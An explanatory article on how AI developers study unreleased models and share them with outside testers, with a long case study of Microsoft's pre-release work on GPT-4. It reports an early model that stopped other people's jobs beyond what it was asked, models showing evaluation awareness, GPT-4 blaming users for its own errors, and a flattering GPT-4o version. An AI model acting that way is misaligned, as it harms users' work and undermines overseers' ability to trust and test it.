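# Studying AI models before release and sharing them with outside experts

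## What an unreleased model is and who gets to see it

Companies that build large AI models finish most of the work on a model well before its release, and the gap can last months. During this time it is a *prerelease model*, a trained AI model that the public cannot yet use. Company staff spend much of the gap on *capability studies*, which are investigations of what a model can and cannot do, using fixed tests, open exploration or both. They sometimes work alone and sometimes include outsiders, who must agree to keep the work confidential. Microsoft researchers studied OpenAI's GPT-4 this way in 2022, months before its release, and doctors, mathematicians, security researchers and government agencies have also had early access to unreleased models. The developer nearly always decides who gets access and on what terms, and people disagree about how developers should use that power.

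### From the training run to release

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns input text into output. In the main training run, or pretraining, the developer's computers repeatedly adjust the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of web pages and other data. Engineers save copies of the model at different points in training, known as *checkpoints* (Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses the word "snapshots"). Checkpoints protect against crashes and let researchers test a model long before it is finished.

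After pretraining, a model can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Further training, called post-training, turns it into an assistant. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which people or other programs grade the model's attempts and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company uses reinforcement learning to make models reason at length before they answer. Post-training also makes a model refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon. Refusal training is one of a model's *safeguards*, the training, filters and monitoring that stop it from helping with harmful requests.

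Developers can also train a model to be helpful without training it to refuse. This "helpful-only" version answers any request, harmful or not. Before release, then, a model usually exists as many checkpoints and several variants, and a tester's results depend on which one the developer provided.

The company's staff usually start using the model while it is still being trained, mostly for programming and research. Anthropic used to allow this as soon as a snapshot did well enough on the tests run during training. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at breaking into computer systems, Anthropic first held that model back for 24 hours while a small group ran about a dozen quick checks of its *alignment*. Alignment is how far a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends. Wider internal use began on 24 February 2026, six weeks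 before Anthropic published the card. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI encrypted the checkpoints and introduced alignment tests that can block internal use, followed by a period of restricted use before staff at large could use the model as a coding agent.

A model used only inside the company that developed it can still do damage there if it has access to the company's code and servers, and outsiders have few ways of finding out. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts AI developers with drug companies, which must submit trial protocols and results to the US regulator before and during testing. Some people inside AI companies are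 uneasy too, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, a November 2026 report by the Axios journalist Mills that drew on more than two dozen sources.

Developers test a model throughout this process. A model that fails a task when given a bare question may succeed with better instructions, software tools or some extra training. Getting a model to show its full ability is called *elicitation*. Helpful-only versions are useful here because a refusal doesn't show whether a model could have done the task. Anthropic tested whether the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign on its own, and it fell well short; the fully trained model refused. *Red teaming* means deliberately trying to make a model fail or do harm, so that the developer can find its faults before release. In any of these tests, a model may recognise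 that it is probably being tested, which can change its behaviour. This recognition is called *evaluation awareness*. Anthropic looked at the internal activity of Mythos Preview during its main behavioural tests and found signs of evaluation awareness in about 29% of transcripts.

The developer then decides whether to release the model, and it can release it to some people while withholding it from everyone else for as long as it likes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual release, gated access and hosted access among the options. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for cyber defence. In September 2026 it released a later model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair explains that they have identical weights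 and different safeguards. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google also decided that month to give its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, a limited release and withhold it from the public for now.

When a developer releases a model, it also publishes a *system card*, a report it has written on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Developers occasionally publish a system card for a model they haven't released. These reports are the main public record of everything described above.

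### Why early testers meet a different model

An early tester may have a stronger model than the public will ever get. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that safeguards on a finished product can hide what the underlying model can do. Evaluators who test only the commercial version can therefore miss a dangerous ability. For this reason, OpenAI has given testers in cybersecurity and biosafety versions both with and without safeguards. An early checkpoint can also be weaker than the released model, since later training may add abilities.

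Early versions also tend to be rougher. Anthropic's staff complained that early versions of Mythos Preview wrote in jargon so dense that even specialists struggled to follow it, and that the model sometimes referred to requests nobody had made. In a more serious case, a researcher asked one early version to stop a single test job that was no longer useful, and it shut down every similar job on the server, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic reports that all the severe incidents it saw came from earlier versions, which it had already tested extensively and shared with some outside pilot users.

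Findings from early versions of a model are hard to interpret. Later training may remove a fault that researchers found, or it may make the model more capable, so that a reassuring result may no longer hold. Readers need to know which version the researchers tested, and whether its safeguards were on, to judge how much of a study applies to the released model.

### The circles of access

Access usually starts with the small internal team that trains the model and runs the first tests, then widens. This team has to find out whether the model works and is safe enough for colleagues to use. In Anthropic's 24-hour review, the testers' findings went into a single recommendation, which the heads of research considered before opening the model to the rest of the company.

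The other employees mostly use the model for their ordinary work. They report oddities, and automated monitors can search the records of their sessions. This is less systematic than a test suite, but it catches different things. The 24-hour review missed the most worrying behaviour of Mythos Preview, which only monitoring of everyday use revealed.

Business partners are firms that may build on the model or buy it. The developer wants them to try it on their own tasks and report where it fails. They can also provide endorsements. OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* quotes a customer whose "early testing" had shown "a significant quality improvement" on complex legal tasks.

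A *domain expert* is a specialist in a field other than AI, such as medicine, law or mathematics, who judges a model's work in that field. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company gave a panel of experts a helpful-only model and had them work through their own biological scenarios from beginning to end. The experts then scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI distinguishes this from red teaming because the experts were judging how useful the answers were, not trying to break a particular safeguard.

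*Third-party evaluators* are organisations outside the developer that test models for dangerous abilities or unsafe behaviour. METR, for example, estimates the length of tasks a model can complete on its own, and Apollo Research has tested OpenAI's models before release. Evaluators normally use their own methods. If an experiment needs more computing power than they have, they may review the developer's methods and evidence instead, as outside assessors did for OpenAI's gpt-oss models in 2025. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the result. The depth of access and the time allowed for testing vary widely.

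Most of these evaluators work from outside the company. An *embedded evaluator* is a third-party evaluator who works inside it, with access close to an employee's. Access can also begin earlier than it used to. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had promised to give outside groups access before training ended, but had not named a partner or set terms.

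Governments mainly test for security threats, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation do this work. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the US government up to 30 days with their most capable models before wider release. An earlier draft had set the period at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Taking part is voluntary, and Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* quotes a clause that rules out mandatory licensing of new models. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September.

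### Four things a developer can share

"Early access" can mean access to the model itself, to its outputs, to the test results, or just knowing that the model exists. A developer can share any one of these and hold back others.

Developers who share a model with outside testers rarely hand over its weights. Instead, the tester sends requests to the developer's servers and reads the responses, and the developer can log the exchanges and cut off access. If even this seems too risky, the developer can show experts only the model's outputs, such as a proof to a mathematician or a diagnosis to a doctor. This is easier to control, but the experts see only what the developer chose to show them and can't ask the model follow-up questions.

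Developers guard a model's test results, both scores and written findings, as well as the model itself. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, out of concern that findings might reveal trade secrets. Even knowing that a model exists is useful to competitors, because it shows them how far along a developer is. Still, developers sometimes disclose such information on purpose. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the model's name, several of its test results and the delays in its training two days before the public could use it.

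People with early access usually sign a *confidentiality agreement*, a contract that limits what they may say, sometimes including that the model exists. OpenAI has published extracts from its agreement, which classify as confidential its unreleased models, their outputs, anything a tester creates or discovers by using the models, and the terms of the agreement itself. Testers need OpenAI's written approval to publish.

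The contract's definition of an unreleased model includes "versions and snapshots", so a tester who worked with an early checkpoint may still need permission to quote it after a later version of the same model has gone on sale. In another extract, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

### The case for sharing and the case against

People who favour early sharing argue that developers do not know enough to judge their own models. The engineers who built a model mostly cannot tell whether its advice on a drug interaction is sound or whether its proof is new, and a fixed test covers only what its writer thought of. A company that keeps the model to itself therefore decides whether to release it using evidence it cannot properly interpret. In their paper on external access, Charnock and colleagues argue that outsiders can expose blind spots and detect dangerous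 abilities that would otherwise be missed, and that governments and the public have better grounds to trust a safety claim when someone independent has been able to check it. Sharing also gives people time to prepare. If a model is going to change how criminals attack software or how students do their homework, the people who maintain the software and run the schools can do a lot with a few months' warning. Keeping the model secret until launch does not soften the change, and it leaves everyone outside the company unprepared.

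Opponents answer that every additional tester is another person who could leak information. Charnock and colleagues think companies can contain most of the risks, but they describe several: a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack, details of a safeguard's weak points could reach people who want to get round it, and evaluators who work for several companies could carry know-how from one to another. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time, and a leak can erase a lead that the developer spent heavily to gain. When the developer picks the testers, approves what they publish and times the results to its launch, the study may amount to academically endorsed advertising rather than research. Early access also gives a firm or laboratory an advantage over rivals that get the model months later. That advantage depends on a private choice, and government involvement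 does not necessarily make the choice fairer. The June 2026 order provides for early access for "trusted partners", and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that there are no public criteria for who counts as one.

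## Microsoft's study of GPT-4 before its release

OpenAI finished the main training run of GPT-4 in August 2022 and released the model on 14 March 2023. A small group at Microsoft had access to it for most of the seven months in between. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, supplied the computers OpenAI used to train its models, and planned to build GPT-4 into its own products. Microsoft researchers published two studies of the model within days of the launch, using nearly opposite approaches. The record of the months before the launch consists largely of participants' recollections, some written down years later.

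### Into the tent

Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, had been visiting OpenAI since its early days, and its language models had not impressed him much. In 2022 he challenged the company to build a model that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American high-school students take for university credit, without training it on the exam's questions. GeekWire reported that he expected this to take two or three years. A few months later OpenAI's leaders came to dinner at his house with an early version of GPT-4, which got 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right and wrote excellent answers to six open-ended ones. Gates's essay, quoted by Zee News, dates the demonstration to September 2022, while Business Insider puts it in August. In a conversation that Microsoft Research published in 2025, Gates recalled that the model had done so well that when it got a question completely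 wrong, the people in the room assumed the mistake was theirs, but the cause turned out to be the model's weakness in mathematics.

People at a dinner cannot tell whether a near-perfect score comes from understanding biology or from having seen very similar questions, and exam-preparation material is widely available online. The same doubt applies to most of what people said about GPT-4 in these months.

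Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, saw a similar demonstration from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, when the model was still codenamed Davinci 3. Lee recalled in a Microsoft Research podcast (2023) that when Brockman asked the model to explain its answers to the biology questions, it replied with chains of cause and effect, joined by the word "because". Lee thought of machine-learning systems as tools for finding correlations, so he asked Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, where the causal analysis was coming from, and Horvitz had no idea. The explanations are weaker evidence of causal reasoning than they must have seemed at the time, since a language model can write a fluent explanation of an answer whether or not it reached the answer that way.

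The demonstration did not convince Lee. He recounts in *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited* that he thought OpenAI's claims couldn't be true, then grew annoyed with colleagues who seemed to be falling for them, then worried that Microsoft was about to make a big bet on the technology. He changed his mind only when he used the model himself.

By then Lee had been "pulled into the tent", as people at Microsoft put it, and could choose a few researchers to join. The first was Sébastien Bubeck, who had spent about a year trying to prove that autoregressive transformers could never reason. (A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most language models. An autoregressive one produces text one piece at a time, each piece depending on those before it.) Bubeck met with Lee and Gates and brought an example of something he believed no such model could do. Gates suggested trying it on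 the model OpenAI had just shown him. The model "solved it on the spot", according to Bubeck, who had moved to OpenAI by the time he told the story to Microsoft Research.

Bubeck was right to give up his claim of impossibility, because a single success disproves it. But one success doesn't show how well the model reasoned in general, and his account doesn't include the problem itself.

### A report with two readers

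Lee's own interest was medicine. He tested the model on the first two steps of the United States Medical Licensing Examination, ran many other tests, and wrote up the results in a report of a couple of hundred pages, hardly sleeping for about a week. He had almost nobody to show it to. In the conversation with Gates and Bubeck, he recalled sending a copy to each of them, though neither is a doctor.

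Lee told Microsoft Research in March 2023 that in early testing GPT-4 handled basic calculus well but made "strange and elementary errors in basic statistics". When a user pointed out a mistake, it sometimes replied that the user had made it. Lee and his colleagues routinely asked a second copy of GPT-4 to check the first copy's work, and found that it readily spotted errors, including those made by human doctors. As the model changed over the months of testing, it made things up less often and became less likely to blame the user.

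Lee and two co-authors later used examples from the report in a book on AI in medicine, which they wrote in secret. In 2025, Lee said that because of the secrecy, "we didn't know what we were talking about". The three had to guess how clinics would use the model, because hardly anyone who worked in a clinic could try it.

A second group, Microsoft's Aether Committee, had a more formal task. The committee, which Horvitz chaired, had worked with the company's leadership in 2017 to write its AI principles. In Microsoft's *Reflections on AI and the future of human flourishing*, he writes that Aether's leaders and engineers got access to GPT-4 in the autumn of 2022 to investigate its possible problems and its wider effects on society. They analysed possible failures of safety, accuracy, privacy and fairness in applications built on the model. Horvitz concentrated on medicine, education and the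 sciences, and later arranged for 20 outside experts to try the model in confidence and write essays about it, which were published as the AI Anthology. His account does not give the committee's results or mention any change that Microsoft or OpenAI made because of them.

### Exploring without a fixed test

About a week after the launch, fourteen Microsoft researchers, including Bubeck, Chandrasekaran, Lee and Horvitz, published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 154-page account of their experiments with GPT-4. They had used an early, text-only version while OpenAI was still developing the model. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people can. The paper's most quoted claim is that GPT-4 could reasonably count as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system.

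Researchers normally measure a model with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Bubeck and colleagues gave two reasons for mostly avoiding them. They had not seen GPT-4's training data, so they had to assume that it contained every published benchmark. They also thought that benchmarks written for narrow tasks would miss the range of the model's abilities, which they considered new. They started instead from a definition of intelligence that a group of psychologists had published in 1994, covering abilities such as reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning from experience. For each ability, they made up tasks that were unlikely to be in the training data, looked at the model's answers, and followed up with harder or stranger versions.

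In an early example, GPT-4 was asked to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, with every line rhyming, and it did. The web has many proofs of this theorem, so the task was largely to put a familiar argument into verse.

In a better test, the researchers asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for making diagrams in scientific papers. The model had to write instructions for placing ovals, lines and triangles at particular coordinates, and it could not look at the result. It produced a crude but recognisable unicorn. To check whether it had merely copied existing code, the researchers removed the horn from its program, altered the rest and asked the model to put the horn back. It put the horn on the head, so it could evidently work out from the coordinates which shape the head was. They also repeated the original request three times over about a month, while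 OpenAI kept training the model, and the drawings became more detailed. This comparison required access to successive unreleased versions.

For programming, the researchers did use benchmarks. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems with automatic tests to check each solution. The early GPT-4 solved 82% of them at the first attempt, against 65% for one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models. HumanEval had been public since 2021, so the answers could have been in GPT-4's training data. The researchers therefore added 100 problems that the practice site LeetCode had posted after 8 October 2022, too late to be in that data. GPT-4 solved 38% of these at the first attempt, about the same as the site's human users. This result is among the hardest in the paper to explain by memorization.

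The mathematics section includes a simplified problem from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad. A function g has the property that for every positive x there is exactly one positive y, call it the partner of x, with g(x) + g(y) ≤ 2xy. The task is to prove that g(x) = x². The main step goes as follows:

- Suppose that g(x) is greater than x² for some x, and let y be its partner.
- Then g(y) must be less than y². Otherwise g(x) + g(y) would be greater than x² + y², which is never less than 2xy, and y could not be the partner of x.
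- But if g(y) is less than y², then g(y) + g(y) is less than 2y², so y is a partner of itself. It is also a partner of x, which is a different number. That gives y two partners, and the problem allows only one.

So g(x) is never greater than x², and a similar argument shows that it is never less. GPT-4 states the inequality in the second step without showing the algebra, and it uses the same letter for different numbers near the end. Bubeck and colleagues counted the proof as correct. The idea is right, but a strict examiner would have taken marks off.

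The paper also describes specific failures. The researchers asked GPT-4 to calculate sums of two products, such as 116 × 114 + 178 × 157, and to give the answer immediately. It was right 58% of the time with single-digit numbers and never right with numbers between 99 and 199. When they told it to write down the intermediate steps first, accuracy rose to 100% for numbers up to 40 and 90% for numbers up to 200. Another test was to write a short poem whose last line used the words of the first in reverse order, with both lines making sense. GPT-4's first line was "I heard his voice across the crowd", which makes no sense backwards. The model also had trouble with software tools that behaved unusually. When given a function that fetched characters in reverse order, it used the function as if it fetched them in the normal order.

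Bubeck and colleagues blamed the way the model generates text. It commits to each word before writing the next, so it can't plan an ending and work back from it. The arithmetic results could also mean that GPT-4 had a milder limitation and could plan if it wrote the plan out. Developers now train models to plan in writing.

### Exam questions with known answers

The other Microsoft study, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023), tested the model on exam questions. Four of the five researchers, including Horvitz, worked at Microsoft, and one worked at OpenAI. They bought official practice material for the medical licensing exam from the organisation that runs it, consisting of 2,173 self-assessment questions and a 376-question sample exam. They put every question to the model in the same format and restricted its answers to a letter, so scoring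 required no judgement. They mainly studied the released version of GPT-4.

To pass, candidates must answer about 60% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. With no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 83.8% on the self-assessment and 84.3% on the sample exam. With five worked examples, it scored 86.7% on both. The paper's introduction presents these higher scores as results without examples, but its tables list them as results with five examples. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored just below the pass mark on both, even with examples. A Google system that specialists had tuned for medicine also scored lower than GPT-4 on a related public benchmark.

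About one question in seven referred to a photograph or graph, which the text-only model did not receive. When given worked examples, GPT-4 still got 70% of these right on the self-assessment and 80% on the sample exam. In one case it identified the cause of a patient's heartburn from the written history, although the question centred on a photograph of the oesophagus. These results are impressive, but they also show that a good test-taker can answer some of these questions without the information a doctor would be expected to use.

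To check whether GPT-4 had memorised test questions, Nori and colleagues tried to get it to reproduce them and measured how closely its text matched the originals. On SQuAD 2.0, a well-known public set of reading questions, GPT-4 reproduced items almost perfectly 17% of the time. On the medical exams, it never reached a 50% match. The researchers acknowledge that a match is good evidence that a question was in the training data, but the absence of a match is only weak evidence that it was not. They also note that the exam material is behind a paywall. Memorisation of the exam questions therefore looks unlikely, although nobody could rule it out without access to the training data.

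Microsoft's researchers also checked whether GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy. When GPT-4 gave its chosen answer a probability of about 96%, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time at the same confidence. This difference may matter more than the exam score to a doctor deciding when to double-check an answer.

One part of the study did depend on privileged access. Nori and colleagues obtained the base model, which is GPT-4 as it was before post-training. These are the scores without worked examples, in per cent:

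| Exam | GPT-3.5 | Released GPT-4 | Base GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment, Step 1 | 49.6 | 83.5 | 85.4 |
| Self-assessment, Step 2 | 48.1 | 84.8 | 90.6 |
| Self-assessment, Step 3 | 50.0 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Sample exam, Step 1 | 51.3 | 80.7 | 84.9 |
| Sample exam, Step 2 | 60.8 | 81.7 | 86.7 |
| Sample exam, Step 3 | 58.4 | 89.8 | 93.4 |

The base model did better on every step. Nori and colleagues reported a difference of 3 to 5% across their tests and suggested that training for safety and obedience had reduced accuracy somewhat. But their tables show that with five worked examples, the gap on these exams shrinks to two points or less. So part of the difference probably came from how the two versions responded to a question without examples, rather than from differences in medical knowledge.

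Besides multiple-choice questions, Step 3 of the exam includes 13 computer simulations in which the candidate manages a patient over time. The study did not score the model on anything of that kind.

### The objections

*Sparks* drew most of the criticism. Nobody outside Microsoft and OpenAI could repeat the work, because the version of GPT-4 it tested was never on sale. Bubeck and colleagues acknowledged this and warned that every number would differ on the released model. They said that the general trends remained the same and referred readers to OpenAI's report for definitive scores. Readers therefore had to trust Microsoft on the trends and OpenAI on the scores, although both companies had a stake in the results.

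OpenAI had also not disclosed what it trained GPT-4 on. Soon after the paper appeared, The Decoder pointed out that a model always does much better on a test that was in its training data, so it was unclear how much of GPT-4's apparent intelligence came from new data. The researchers tried to address this by inventing unusual tasks, which partly worked. GPT-4 is unlikely to have seen a unicorn in TikZ with its horn removed, and the later LeetCode problems address the concern more directly. But the researchers had no access to the training data either, so they could say only that their own tasks were unlikely to be in it.

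Selection is a harder problem to answer. Apart from the benchmarks and the arithmetic, the paper consists mostly of single exchanges chosen by the researchers, so a reader can't tell whether a striking answer was typical or the best of twenty. Bubeck and colleagues conceded that their approach was somewhat subjective and informal and might not meet the usual standards of scientific evaluation. They thought it was a useful first step with a model this new. That seems fair for finding out what to test next, but the approach provides only weak evidence for a claim about general intelligence.

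The researchers worked for Microsoft, which was already promoting GPT-4 to the public through its search engine when the paper came out. The Decoder remarked that the work was "good publicity for GPT-4" whatever one made of the argument. The paper did describe GPT-4's failures at length, which an advertisement would not have done. It also qualified its headline claim heavily. In a passage that The Decoder quotes, the researchers wrote that GPT-4 was not perfect at what it did, did not come close to doing everything a person can, and had no motives or goals of its own. With those qualifications, the claim is roughly that GPT-4 was more general than earlier models, which few people disputed and which hardly required the term AGI.

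These criticisms apply less to the medical study. It involved the same corporate interest, but anyone with a GPT-4 subscription and the money to buy the practice questions could check its main result.

### After the public had the model

The released version's medical scores clearly show a large improvement over GPT-3.5. However, the released model did not match some of the early version's results. OpenAI's technical report gave the released GPT-4 a score of 67% on HumanEval, while *Sparks* reported 82% for the early version. Differences in prompting and further training may each account for some of that gap. In a talk at MIT that March, Bubeck said that the unicorn drawings had also deteriorated once OpenAI began training the model for safety, so paying users could not get the best drawing from the released version.

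The exam scores held up, but people came to think they meant less. Bubeck told Microsoft Research in 2025 that the licensing exam is a great test for human beings and "not a great test to give to an AI". He cited a study of diagnosis in which doctors benefited little from ChatGPT's help, even though it was more accurate than they were. Doctors working alone were right about 75% of the time, ChatGPT alone about 90%, and doctors using ChatGPT 80%.

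Lee had arrived at a different kind of test. He describes a fictional patient to each new model and proposes a list of possible diagnoses with two deliberate errors, a textbook mistake and an omission. By 2025 all the good models could follow the case, but they had difficulty telling him he was wrong, a problem no multiple-choice exam would have caught. One version of GPT-4o praised the creativity of his list, and OpenAI withdrew that version because it flattered users too much.

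### The trial in India

While the researchers worked in secret, some members of the public were already getting answers from the model without knowing it. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was meant to prevent this. In a policy paper for the British government's AI safety summit, Microsoft (2023) said the two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021 to review powerful models before their first release. The board considered documents that staff had prepared on a model's risks and the tests they had run. Microsoft then did a separate safety review of any product that used the model. Microsoft names GPT-4 as one of the models that went through the board, but doesn't mention that some users had used it before the board reviewed it.

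In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. He said he had heard that Microsoft did not get the board's approval before the test. By his account, the board learned of it from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

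In the first version of the article, which the NZ Herald reprinted, a Microsoft spokesman denied that the tests in India had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. In the updated version, Roose (2024) reported that Microsoft had looked again and now admitted to "a small flight" in which some of Bing's results came from an early form of GPT-4. A flight is a trial in which a company shows a new feature to some of its users. The spokesman also confirmed that the board had not reviewed the tests in advance, though it approved them later.

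The main point is settled because the company with the most reason to deny it has admitted it. Windows Central, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, said people saw the test as a major breach of confidence. The danger to users was probably small. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, said that this model had not posed a huge risk. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she was concerned about the precedent, because the company needed safety processes that people reliably followed as the technology grew more powerful.

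It is harder to establish how strangely Bing behaved in India and whether GPT-4 was responsible. Fortune found a November 2022 complaint from a user named Gupta that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney "became rude" after a comparison with another robot. That fits Kokotajlo's account. But Microsoft told Semafor in 2023 that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using earlier models. It is unclear from the later admission which users got answers from GPT-4, so Gupta may have been talking to a different model.

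Microsoft launched Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, in February 2023, a month before OpenAI released the model under its own name. Red teams had tested the application repeatedly by then, and Microsoft's researchers had been studying the model for months. OpenAI had warned Microsoft that its early model could give "inaccurate or bizarre" answers, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*. Users soon found that in long conversations the chatbot turned hostile or said it wanted to be human. Microsoft responded by limiting the number of exchanges per session.

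## GPT-4 shared in confidence with scholars and doctors

Microsoft's researchers could check whether the programs GPT-4 wrote would run, but few of them could judge whether its medical advice was safe or how lawyers and teachers would use it. So in the months before the release, two of the company's senior scientists recruited outsiders. Eric Horvitz invited twenty scholars and professionals to try the model in confidence and write essays about it. Peter Lee brought in a doctor, and later a journalist, to write a book on medicine with him. The argument for both projects was that patients, students and professionals would start using the model as soon as they could get it, so experts in the relevant fields should see it first.

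In his foreword to *The AI Revolution in Medicine* (2023), by Lee, Goldberg and Kohane, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recalls that he and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, decided to give a small number of people early access to GPT-4. They wanted to learn what the model would mean for a few important areas, including medicine. Altman thought every field affected by AI would need to make a similar effort.

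### The AI Anthology

Horvitz ran his project, the AI Anthology, with OpenAI's support. He gave each contributor confidential access to GPT-4 and three case studies, on education, scientific exploration and medicine, drawn from his own sessions with the model. He asked them to concentrate on how this technology and its successors might contribute to human flourishing, and how society could guide it towards the greatest benefit. Contributors received no payment. Microsoft published the essays in weekly batches of four from 30 May to 26 June 2023, with a notice that the views were the contributors' alone. The first batch appeared eleven weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, too late to serve as a warning before the release.

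Wachter (2023), in *Will GPT-4 be the technology that finally transforms healthcare for the better?*, comes closest to describing a capability study. He chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, and he gave the model a series of clinical cases hard enough to challenge the best doctors. He rated its reasoning as similar to that of a very good medical resident (a qualified doctor still in specialist training), well above a novice and a little below an expert. He was also impressed by how it handled insurance paperwork and predicted how busy an emergency department would be. His job makes him well placed to compare the model with residents, but he doesn't print the cases or the answers, so readers can't check his rating.

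Wachter expected far more benefit than harm. His main worry was training. As long as the model sometimes makes things up, a doctor has to approve its advice. He asked how doctors would stay alert if it were right 98% of the time, and how they would learn to manage without it. He compared them to inexperienced pilots who had crashed when a normally reliable system failed and they could no longer fly the plane themselves.

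In *Embracing change and resetting expectations*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2023) writes that GPT-4 could imitate an expert's answer persuasively, but that the answer was often nonsense when he looked closely. The style of a hopeless human proof usually gives it away, but the model's bad proofs had no such signs, so he had to read them line by line. Even so, the nonsense often mentioned the right concepts, and an expert could sometimes rework it into a correct and original argument. When he gave the model the first few pages of a new paper, it produced half a dozen intelligent questions that an expert might ask at a talk on the paper.

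Tao predicted that by 2026, AI would be a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research if it was used properly and combined with tools such as proof checkers. That was a good forecast. In *AI Is Ready for Primetime in Math and Theoretical Physics*, an article on OpenAI's own site, Nicholson (2026) reports that Tao compared an OpenAI model in September 2024 to "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student" and called the models of March 2026 "ready for primetime".

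Tao was less confident about mathematicians. In his essay, he asked how journals and graduate schools would cope once a student with an AI could produce an entry-level paper in less than a day, and he thought they were "largely unprepared". Three years later, at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, he explained why mathematicians need to start asking philosophical questions about their field's goals and values, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). This suggests that his early warning had not been enough to make them start.

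In the most critical of these essays, *What should we want from machines?*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) imagines a drug called fantasia that makes people healthier, happier and longer-lived, but also content to lie in bed all day and withdraw from work, politics and each other. He thinks most people would refuse to release such a drug, however impressive the chemistry, because a good life includes meaning and some control over what happens. Language models could have a similar effect if they took over the tasks that give people's work its meaning.

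Acemoglu wanted developers to build tools that give workers new things to do, and to stop treating machine intelligence as the goal. He also wanted them to redesign language models to work like an advanced, personalised Wikipedia that tells users how reliable a claim is and where experts disagree, and leaves the decision to them. He expected this to make technology industry leaders less rich. Microsoft still published the essay, which suggests it accepted criticism as well as praise.

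Acemoglu had been sceptical about AI, but several hours with GPT-4 impressed him. Those hours had little effect on his argument, which continues one from a book he had just written with Simon Johnson. He could probably have made most of the argument after using ChatGPT for an afternoon.

Nita Farahany, a professor of law and philosophy at Duke University, had GPT-4 summarise scientific articles and discuss philosophical problems. It wrote accurately and pointed her to useful sources, but it also invented facts and was sometimes frustratingly banal. In *Cultivating cognitive liberty in the age of generative AI*, Farahany (2023) concludes that users need to watch how the answers influence their thinking. She argues for "cognitive liberty", a right to self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences, and for new legal rights against mental manipulation.

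### Who was invited and what Horvitz asked them

Microsoft (2023) lists twenty contributors, including four in healthcare and four in engineering, mathematics and science. There are three each in business and economics, education and history, law, and mental health. The contributors include the presidents of the US National Academy of Sciences and the National Academy of Engineering, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist and a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Seventeen of the twenty worked in the United States.

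A company might choose people like this because they have reputations to lose, so it can trust them with a secret, and because others in their fields listen to them. Several ran institutions that would have to adapt. But people at the top of a profession do less of the routine work that a language model was likely to change first. The list has no nurse, schoolteacher or trade unionist. It also has nobody whose stated field is computer security, although Horvitz writes that he had been thinking about how malicious actors might use the technology.

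In both set questions, Horvitz assumed that the technology would do good, and asked how much and in what way. He acknowledged this in his introduction, writing that the questions stress long-term thinking and "maintaining an optimistic perspective". He also listed concerns there, including lost jobs, credit for artists and unintended harm, but didn't make any of them a set question. His case studies came from the three fields he had been exploring, where he saw great potential.

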